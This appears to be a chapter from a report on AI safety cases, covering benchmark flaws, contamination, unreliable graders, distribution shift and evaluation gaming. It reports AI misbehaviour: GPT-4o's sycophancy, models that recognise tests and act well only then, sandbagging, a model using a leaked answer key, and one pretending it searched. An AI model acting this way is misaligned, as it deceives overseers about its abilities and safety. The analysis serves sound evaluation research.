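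Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most papers (78.2%) defined the property being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

In 12.3% of cases, the designers took all their questions from data that was easily available. This can bias a score in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues point out that mathematics exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on such an exam may struggle with larger numbers, so its score can overstate its ability.

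The percentages are approximate. A single expert judged most of the papers, and when a second expert read 46 of them, agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies build for themselves and never submit to a conference. Safety cases often rely on these tests, which could be better or worse than the ones reviewed. Even so, a developer who cites a public benchmark in a safety case can't assume that its designers justified it.

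### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, for example by improving its instructions, giving it tools or allowing more attempts. Without it, a low score may show only that the testers did a poor job.

Suppose testers give a model one attempt at each task in a hacking test and no way to run its code. If the model would succeed on one attempt in 50, a single attempt fails 98% of the time, but a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Bean and colleagues cite tests by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers the model rarely gave.

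A model can also fail a test because of the answer format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, and producing that format can itself be difficult. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries.

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies did too little to elicit their models' capabilities and so underestimated them. He also objected that companies reported fairly strong results on dangerous tasks without explaining why those results indicated safety. The second complaint would hold even with perfect elicitation, because a company still has to say what score would be too high.

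Sometimes a test question never reaches the model being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers, programs that screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged prompts were not passed to the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who used the API, the interface for programmers, got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Evaluators who didn't check could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5, or scored a classifier's refusal as a lack of ability.

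Testers should count the refusals if the claim is about the product with its classifiers. But the refusals are not evidence that Fable 5 itself lacks the ability, and using the test to support that claim would probably make the model look weaker than it is.

Elicitation has no clear stopping point, because testers could always try another prompt or give the model another week. A developer can at least report how much effort the testers made and compare it with the effort a capable attacker could make. Even after thorough elicitation, a model could still get a low score by deliberately underperforming.

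### Broken questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of coding ability, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers remove unsuitable problems from an older benchmark. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, explains that a bad test could lead the company to underestimate or overestimate a model in important risk categories.

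OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test so strict that it rejected correct fixes. For instance, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs and the description covered only one.

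These faults make models look weaker than they are. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so a model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so people could easily have mistaken the test's limits for the models'.

Models had seen some of the test's answers in training, which is known as contamination and makes them look stronger. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-problem test. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

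To find out how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce a fix or details of a problem description. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

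The two kinds of fault partly offset each other, but nobody can recover a model's true ability by assuming they cancel out. OpenAI's audit was also much better at finding strict tests than lenient ones, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, and models will usually pass a test that accepts bad fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reported one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI later published its own audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter searched all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the full set. A parallel review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about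 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

Most of the faults (strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions) make models look weaker. Lenient tests make models look stronger by accepting incomplete fixes. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%.

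If the broken 30% had all been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, but the best had reached 80.3%. Lenient tests don't seem to account for the whole difference, because by the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task and passed every task with a lenient test would have scored only about 75%. Models must have passed some of the other broken tasks too, perhaps by guessing the missing detail or having seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

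Even mathematics tests, where a problem can have a single correct answer, can contain many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, and a model that fails to solve it is unlikely to match the key by chance. Such errors make models look weaker, so they would favour a developer who argues that a model can't do advanced mathematics.

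Correcting a flawed test sometimes barely changes the result. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reports that the model solved 11 problems in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still solved 8 of them, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The rerun let Anthropic measure how much the fault had inflated the score.

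If the coding-agent company cites a high coding score to show that its agent is careful with databases, contamination could hide a lack of skill. If it cites a low score to show that the agent couldn't write a script to get round the permission filter, the agent could have that ability and have scored low because the tasks were broken.

### Unreliable graders

Developers often use a language model to grade another model's answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that such graders may miss harmful information, or score longer answers or models from their own company too highly. A grader may also rate an answer containing harmful instructions as safe because it includes a warning.

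A grader that misses losses weakens even a very large test. If it misses a share m of the losses and records n tasks as clean, the rule of three becomes:

upper 95% limit on the loss rate ≈ 3 / (n(1 − m))

The coding-agent company claims that losses occur in at most one in 10,000 tasks, but when the grader misses half of all losses, 30,000 tasks with no detected loss support a limit of only one in 5,000.

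False reports of losses also matter when losses are rare. Suppose the grader wrongly reports a loss in one clean task out of 1,000. In 30,000 tasks, an agent exactly at the limit would cause about 3 real losses, and the grader would add about 30 false reports. Someone has to read all the reports to find the real losses, and after dismissing 20 in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

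Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, but high agreement can be meaningless. If one task in 10,000 involves a leak, a grader that marks everything as clean will agree with a perfect human expert 99.99% of the time. The company should instead plant leaks in the test records and count how many the grader finds. If it finds all 100 planted leaks, the rule of three still allows a miss rate of up to about 3%, and real leaks may be harder to spot than planted ones.

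Knowing how often people agree with one another also helps in interpreting a model's score. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced TASTE, a test of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. Business Standard reports that the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. If the researchers agreed with one another only 65% of the time, the model would be doing nearly as well as it could. Judging research proposals is also quite different from spotting a leaked password.

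Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers who study how AI affects its users, lists the "circular" grader, a model that grades itself or a related model, among the common problems. Such a grader may favour the tested model, and it can also share its blind spots. Suppose the model in the coding agent doesn't identify pasting customer records into a public bug report as a leak. A grader built on the same model may miss the leak too and mark the task as clean. This makes the tested model look safer than it is, and it is the same common-cause failure that can defeat two safeguards at once. Using another company's model as the grader should help, though models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text and may share some blind spots.

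### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published its account the following week, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update did well in the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release. Its offline evaluations, run before a model reaches the public, generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

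The lack of a sycophancy test was a gap in the list of hazards, like the coding-agent company's failure to list insecure code. The A/B test also had a construct validity problem. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being told they are right, so a sycophantic model can do well because of its sycophancy.

Part of the training had the same weakness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, so OpenAI was training the model partly to win users' approval, and it later treated that approval as a reason for release. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check.

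Some of OpenAI's expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none of them identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good test results over their impression and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good. That promise will be hard to keep, because the testers will sometimes be wrong, and OpenAI will then have delayed a good model with no measurement to justify it.

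## Results that do not hold after deployment: distribution shift

Suppose the coding-agent company has repaired its grader and retested the agent with the permissions that customers will give it. The clean results on the 3,000 tasks are now accurate, but they may still lack external validity because customers will bring tasks and conditions that the testers did not try.

Results often do not hold after deployment because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people test a system and those in which they use it. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. For example, customers might ask for more database migrations than the testers did, although the right way to do each migration stays the same.

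In other cases, the same input comes to need a different response. For example, a customer might tell the agent every Friday to empty a folder of temporary exports. This is harmless until the accounts department starts keeping invoices there, after which obeying the same instruction destroys data. Whether the input has stayed the same depends partly on what the agent can see. If it lists the folder's contents before deleting anything, the invoices become part of its input, and the testers could have included a folder like that.

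### Correcting for a different mix

If only the mix changes, testers can correct for it by reweighting. They sort the tasks into kinds and work out the failure rate for each kind:

failure rate in the test = Σ pₖfₖ

failure rate in use = Σ qₖfₖ

Here fₖ is the failure rate on tasks of kind k, pₖ is the share of such tasks in the test, and qₖ is their share in deployment. Weighting each test result by qₖ/pₖ gives the same answer.

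Suppose the coding agent loses data in 1 of 200 long sessions, where it works on one job for hours, and in 1 of 100,000 short ones. Long sessions are slow and expensive to run, so they make up only 1% of the test. Customers buy the agent mostly for big jobs, and 30% of their sessions are long.

In the test: 0.01 × 1/200 + 0.99 × 1/100,000 ≈ 0.6 in 10,000

In use: 0.30 × 1/200 + 0.70 × 1/100,000 ≈ 15 in 10,000

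The company's claim of fewer than one data loss in 10,000 tasks is true for the testers' mix of tasks but false for the customers' mix, on which the same agent loses data 25 times as often.

The test would probably not have revealed the problem because it included only about 30 long sessions. With that mix, 3,000 tasks have an 84% chance of showing no loss, whereas 3,000 tasks with the customers' mix would have had about a 99% chance of showing at least one.

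Reweighting the results afterwards still gives an estimated loss rate of zero, because zero losses multiplied by any weight is zero. But it does show how little the company knows. Thirty long sessions without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of nearly one in ten for such sessions. If 30% of sessions are long, the overall rate could be almost 3 in 100.

The company should have made long sessions a larger share of the test than it expected them to be in actual use, then corrected the results for the difference. If 600 of the 3,000 test tasks had been long sessions, the test would have had about a 95% chance of finding a loss, even if customers rarely used long sessions.

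The correction works only if the test includes every kind of task that customers bring. If pₖ is zero, there is no failure rate to reweight. Suppose one customer task in 1,000 is of a kind that no tester tried. The agent might lose data on none of these tasks or on all of them, so they alone could raise the loss rate to ten times the limit. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone whose wind model was trained on data that left out the local winds around tall buildings.

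The failure rate for each kind must also be the same in use as in the test. It can differ just because the kinds are too broad. For example, testers' two-hour sessions and customers' eight-hour sessions may both count as "long", but the agent may do much worse in the eighth hour.

### When more than the mix changes

Ordinary shift leaves the system alone and assumes that users aren't trying to break it. Four other changes are harder to deal with.

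| Change | Example for the coding agent | What reweighting can do |
|---|---|---|
| Users search for failures | Somebody tries hundreds of wordings until one makes the agent reveal a password | Very little, because users can repeat and share whatever works |
| Somebody alters the system | The supplier fine-tunes the model (trains it further), or a customer adds new tools or a memory of earlier sessions | Nothing, unless the company has measured the altered system's failure rates |
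| The system changes its surroundings | The agent works more and more on code that it wrote itself, and staff stop checking its changes | Correct for the new mix of code if the test included such code, but not for the lost checks |
| Threats or defences move on | Criminals start hiding instructions in public code libraries, or a backup service closes | Correct for known threats becoming more or less common, but not for new threats or weaker defences |

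An average failure rate is of limited use when people search for failures, because they will use the one wording in a million that works. Measuring how much effort the search takes is more informative. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of reliably defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

### The Epic sepsis model

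Hospitals faced several of these changes at once when they used software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that sells medical-records software, developed a sepsis model on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

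In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of stays.

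Some of the gap may come from how people measured success, not only from differences between patients. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may have recognised the illness and started to treat it, which leaves traces in the records the model uses. A model can therefore score well by detecting the doctors' response, without giving them any warning. Testing in a new hospital exposed this problem of construct validity but could not separate it neatly from distribution shift.

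The patients did change later. In April 2020 the same hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because the pandemic had set off so many spurious ones, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should reduce the differences between hospitals, but it wouldn't have helped much in April 2020, because a hospital's records from the year before were also out of date.

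### Waymo and stopped school buses

In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. The taxis would slow or stop for the bus and then move off too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, traces this to a software release of 20 August. Waymo had already designed its vehicles to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and some vehicles wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove on.

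Waymo had changed the system, while the streets and buses were the same as before. When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, it noted that Waymo's vehicles had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. The first 100 million miles came before the faulty release, so they were no evidence about the release's new prediction method. A safety case that relied on those miles would have needed a separate argument that the release had not made the vehicles less safe.

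Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the company deployed the release widely. Its engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Its vehicles probably drove about 18 million miles from mid-September to mid-November, which works out to one citation every 1.5 million miles. Most of those miles didn't include a stopped school bus, so this rate doesn't measure how often a vehicle that meets one drives past it, which is what parents would want to know.

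The incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. If it is right, the immediate cause was the worker's wrong answer, which even perfect tests of the repair to the August fault would have missed.

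In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is limited evidence against the fix, because the fault was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete and almost a year had passed since. Most incidents could have happened in the longer period even if they had become several times rarer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the vehicles encountered in each period and what caused each incident.

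### Comparing forecasts with real use

Developers of language models can measure the gap between test and use by forecasting how a model will behave after release and then checking the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers did this for several versions of GPT-5. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. A third model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked the new model's answers to real users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

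The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates of misbehaviour. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. That comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the usual tests don't cover other kinds of misbehaviour.

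A much simpler forecast, that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation did better on 8 of those. These large changes matter most for a safety case, but nobody knows before release which kinds will have them.

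The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If a company knows that its forecasts can be five times too low, it needs a forecast of at most one loss in 50,000 to claim a limit of one in 10,000. For an error of 21 times, it would need a forecast of at most about one in 210,000.

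To find the source of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on the start of its own users' conversations. This removed the difference in the mix of conversations, so any remaining gap came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Reweighting the conversations would therefore have corrected the smaller part of the problem. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the test answers with different software from the product's, which they have since fixed.

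These results are encouraging for ordinary chat, but the same grader scored both the forecasts and the real answers. If it misses some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Agents are harder to simulate because their commands have effects. If testers let an unreleased agent work on a customer's live database, it could cause the loss they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the replies of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model got the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples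 of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, that share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The coding-agent company could use this method, though a simulated database that looks real might still react differently from the real one to a rare destructive command.

Researchers outside the company usually have to work with older, public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, to forecast rates of misbehaviour. The forecasts were within about three times the real rates on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But for six kinds of agent misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Most of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages,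 and few resembled an agent's work, so weighting could not make up for how rarely these situations appeared.

Even with recent data, a simulation can still miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for that afterwards, as the coding-agent company could do with long sessions. They acknowledge that this would not find a failure that depends on a new ability if old conversations don't trigger it.

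### Stating and enforcing limits

A safety case is about a stated use in a stated environment, so the company could narrow the use. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that work on the most capable models often assesses their abilities apart from any particular deployment. They want a safety case to cover the whole system in use. The model's developer can't do this alone because it doesn't know every product other companies will build on its model.

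If the coding-agent company sold its agent only for short sessions, the loss rate would fall to one in 100,000. It would also lose customers who bought the agent for big jobs, though some might split an eight-hour migration into twenty short sessions. If the danger comes from the migration rather than the session length, the limit would then achieve nothing. The company also has to be able to enforce any limit it sets. It can measure session length, but it may not know whether a customer's backups work.

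Waymo has used operating limits as an emergency measure. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty vehicles detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the same day, while working on a permanent remedy, the company used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its vehicles could drive if they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. A limit can take effect long before engineers have repaired a fault, but this one works only as well as the company can predict when a road will flood. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its vehicles were entering flooded streets.

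### Expiry and renewal

A safety case can also state in advance when people must stop relying on it. The coding agent's expected loss rate reaches one in 10,000 when long sessions make up about 1.8% of the total, so the company could write that its case expires if their share rises above that. Because the company can count long sessions in its logs, the case could expire before many customers had lost data. But the 1.8% figure depends on knowing the loss rate for each kind of session, and a company that has tested 30 long sessions without a loss doesn't know the rate for long sessions. It would have to set a much lower limit or test more long sessions first.

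The case should also expire when somebody changes the model, its tools or its permissions. But if an outside supplier updates the model without notice, the company won't know that its case has expired. The company could require a fixed version by contract, or run the same tasks every day and check whether the results change. Planned updates are difficult too, because a company that releases software every few weeks will want quick renewals, which can become a formality.

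After a deployed system fails, much depends on who decides that it may go back into use. In April and May 2026, Waymo vehicles repeatedly drove into motorway construction zones, and Waymo twice restricted its own motorway driving. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed motorway service on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, three of its vehicles entered a section of motorway near San Francisco that was closed for work. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from every motorway in the state until the company demonstrates that its corrections work, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo itself had judged the June repair sufficient, but this time it must convince a regulator that doesn't profit from the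 service.

### Monitoring and dynamic safety cases

Monitoring can catch changes that nobody predicted. If customers run a million tasks a month and 30% of them are long sessions, the coding agent will lose data about 1,500 times a month. The company would reach its promised limit of 100 losses in two days, and would almost certainly notice if customers reported them. But many leaks go unreported because the files are still there. For a harm as serious as mass deaths, waiting for the first case to reveal the problem is far too late.

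People also need time to act on what monitoring finds. Waymo began installing its fix six weeks after the first school-bus incident it detected. The regulator's first warning came from the press rather than from that monitoring system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that the agency opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident.

Some researchers want to connect monitoring to the safety case. In a "dynamic" safety case, software links each claim to current measurements and flags or updates the claim when the measurements change. Lee and colleagues propose such a system with three parts. One helps the developer build and update the case, another lets a government body or outside auditor check it, and the third keeps a register of approved versions. For the coding agent, the system could recalculate the expected loss rate every night from the latest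 share of long sessions.

This would be an improvement on a document that nobody opens after the release. But the software can update only the quantities that somebody chose to measure. It would track the share of long sessions and would not detect that the agent writes insecure login pages. And if the company may renew its case on any day when the figures look good, frequent updates have the same effect as repeating a test until the agent passes.

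A dynamic case also needs a rule for what happens to the product while a claim is in doubt. Waymo restricted its vehicles the same day the flooded road exposed a fault. Its chronology of the school-bus fault lists no restriction on driving near school buses before the fix, and the last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, three days before the fix was fully installed. The coding-agent company could decide before release that if the loss rate becomes uncertain, it will switch off long sessions until an outside reviewer approves a new case. It would lose business with each false alarm, so the rule is easier to agree to before customers depend on those sessions.

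## Systems that behave differently under test: evaluation gaming

Even if the coding-agent company tests its agent on exactly the kind of work customers bring, the agent might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. A database with ten rows and a customer called "Example Ltd" could be enough for it to detect this.

Long before AI developers faced this problem, psychologists found that people change their behaviour when they know they are being measured, an effect called reactivity. Someone who keeps a food diary for a study, for example, may eat less that week. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962) describes Martin Orne's attempt to find a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to do it. He gave them 2,000 sheets of additions, and they were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Orne concluded that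 volunteers try to work out what an experimenter wants and supply it. He called the clues they look for demand characteristics.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in British monetary policy in 1975. A statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control the economy. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." This can happen even if the thing being measured has no awareness. If the company rewrites its agent's instructions until the agent passes all 3,000 tasks, the pass rate will rise whether or not the agent can recognise a test.

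### Which kinds need intent

People use "gaming" for several different things, and only some of them require anyone to be trying to change the result.

| | Example for the coding agent | Effect on the result | Does it need intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The agent can tell a test database from a customer's | None, unless the agent acts on it | No |
| Sandbagging | The agent writes clumsy scripts on purpose, so that it seems unable to get round the permission filter | Ability looks too low | Yes, by definition |
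| Good behaviour only under test | The agent makes backups only when the database looks like a test copy | The agent looks too safe | No, a habit from training is enough |
| Cheating on the task | The agent edits the record that the grader reads | Usually, the agent looks too capable or too safe | No, the agent may simply have learned that this earns a good score |
| Training towards the test | The developer adjusts the agent until it passes these particular tasks | The agent looks too safe or too capable | Not the agent's, and the developer may not mean to mislead anyone either |

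A test record can look the same whether or not the model intends to behave differently under test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a developer could cause underperformance by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only teaching the model not to show it. The safety case would be wrong either way, but the fix would differ. Bigger test databases will solve the problem if the agent has only learned to be careful with ten-row databases, but an agent that is trying to pass may find another clue that it is being tested.

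Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may misbehave in a test because it has noticed that nothing there has real consequences. Such a model could still cause harm if it mistook a real system for a simulated one, as some of Anthropic's models did in the hacking tests that reached real organisations.

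Several kinds of evaluation gaming can occur together. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed that some web-research questions were oddly specific, guessed that they came from the BrowseComp benchmark, then found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) observes that the model got round the benchmark using the same skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

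### Why more tests do not help

Suppose the agent loses data on 1% of the tasks it takes for real, and never on a task it recognises as a test. It recognises 99% of tests. If s is the share of tests it recognises and f is its loss rate on tasks it takes for real, then:

loss rate in the test = (1 − s)f = 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

In testing, the agent lost data on 1 task in 10,000, which is exactly the company's limit. But if the agent never mistakes a customer's task for a test, it will lose data on 1 customer task in 100. At a million tasks a month, customers would suffer 10,000 losses instead of 100.

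The company might try to settle the matter with a bigger test. The table shows what it would typically find.

| Test tasks | Expected losses | 95% interval for the loss rate, per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

The rate in actual use is 100 per 10,000. More tests reduce the random error in the estimate but not the bias, which is the gap between what the test measures and what happens in use, so the company would become more certain of a figure that is a hundred times too low.

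Less recognisable tests would help much more. If the agent recognised only 90% of them, it would lose data on 1 test task in 1,000, and 3,000 tasks would have a 95% chance of showing at least one loss, compared with 26% if it recognised 99%. A trial on 300 real tasks, for customers with good backups, would also have a 95% chance of showing a loss, and test recognition would not bias its estimate.

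Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between a model's behaviour under test and in use the Evaluation Differential, and prove that an average over both situations cannot reveal it. If half the data come from tests and half from use, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use scores 50%, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both. The coding-agent company is in a worse position than this example assumes, because all of its data come from tests.

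A gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use undermines some claims more than others. If an agent deletes a backup during a test, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. Claims about how often a model misbehaves are more vulnerable. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of tests and its developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often when it does not detect a test, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. They think claims about deception and hidden ability are the most vulnerable, because a model has the most reason to suppress those behaviours when it recognises a test.

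A model can also behave differently under test without being aware that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that its grader's sycophancy scores for a model differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. A test made up only of questions would therefore misjudge how sycophantic the model is toward people who make statements.

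### How well models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, was the first systematic attempt to measure this ability. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis model. Here it is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. According to Li and colleagues, the highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

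Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether somebody needed the output or only wanted to score it. The AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

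These figures depend a good deal on method. Questions that reveal one model's awareness can work badly on another, and using the same questions for every model understated awareness by up to 0.08. The source of the real-use transcripts also matters. Every model that judged them rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those from OpenAI's or Google's models, and which model produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A ranking of models by awareness may therefore partly reflect whose transcripts the researchers collected.

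The invented coding agent is much better at telling tests from real tasks than a model with an AUROC of 0.89. If a model's scores for tests and for real tasks follow bell curves of equal width, a model at 0.89 that recognised 99% of tests would also mistake about 72% of real tasks for tests. If the agent made the same mistakes and behaved well on every task it took for a test, it would lose data on about 28 customer tasks in 10,000. The measured rate in tests would still be one in 10,000, so the company's figure would be 28 times too low instead of 100 times.

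Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers had checked. The transcripts of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from any given company's traffic. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily think about it while working, or behave differently if it does.

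### Awareness that models do not mention

Developers can also look for comments such as "this may be a test" in a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research found such comments in up to a third of its scheming tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic figures reported by Li and colleagues, the share of transcripts with such comments rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting these comments gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

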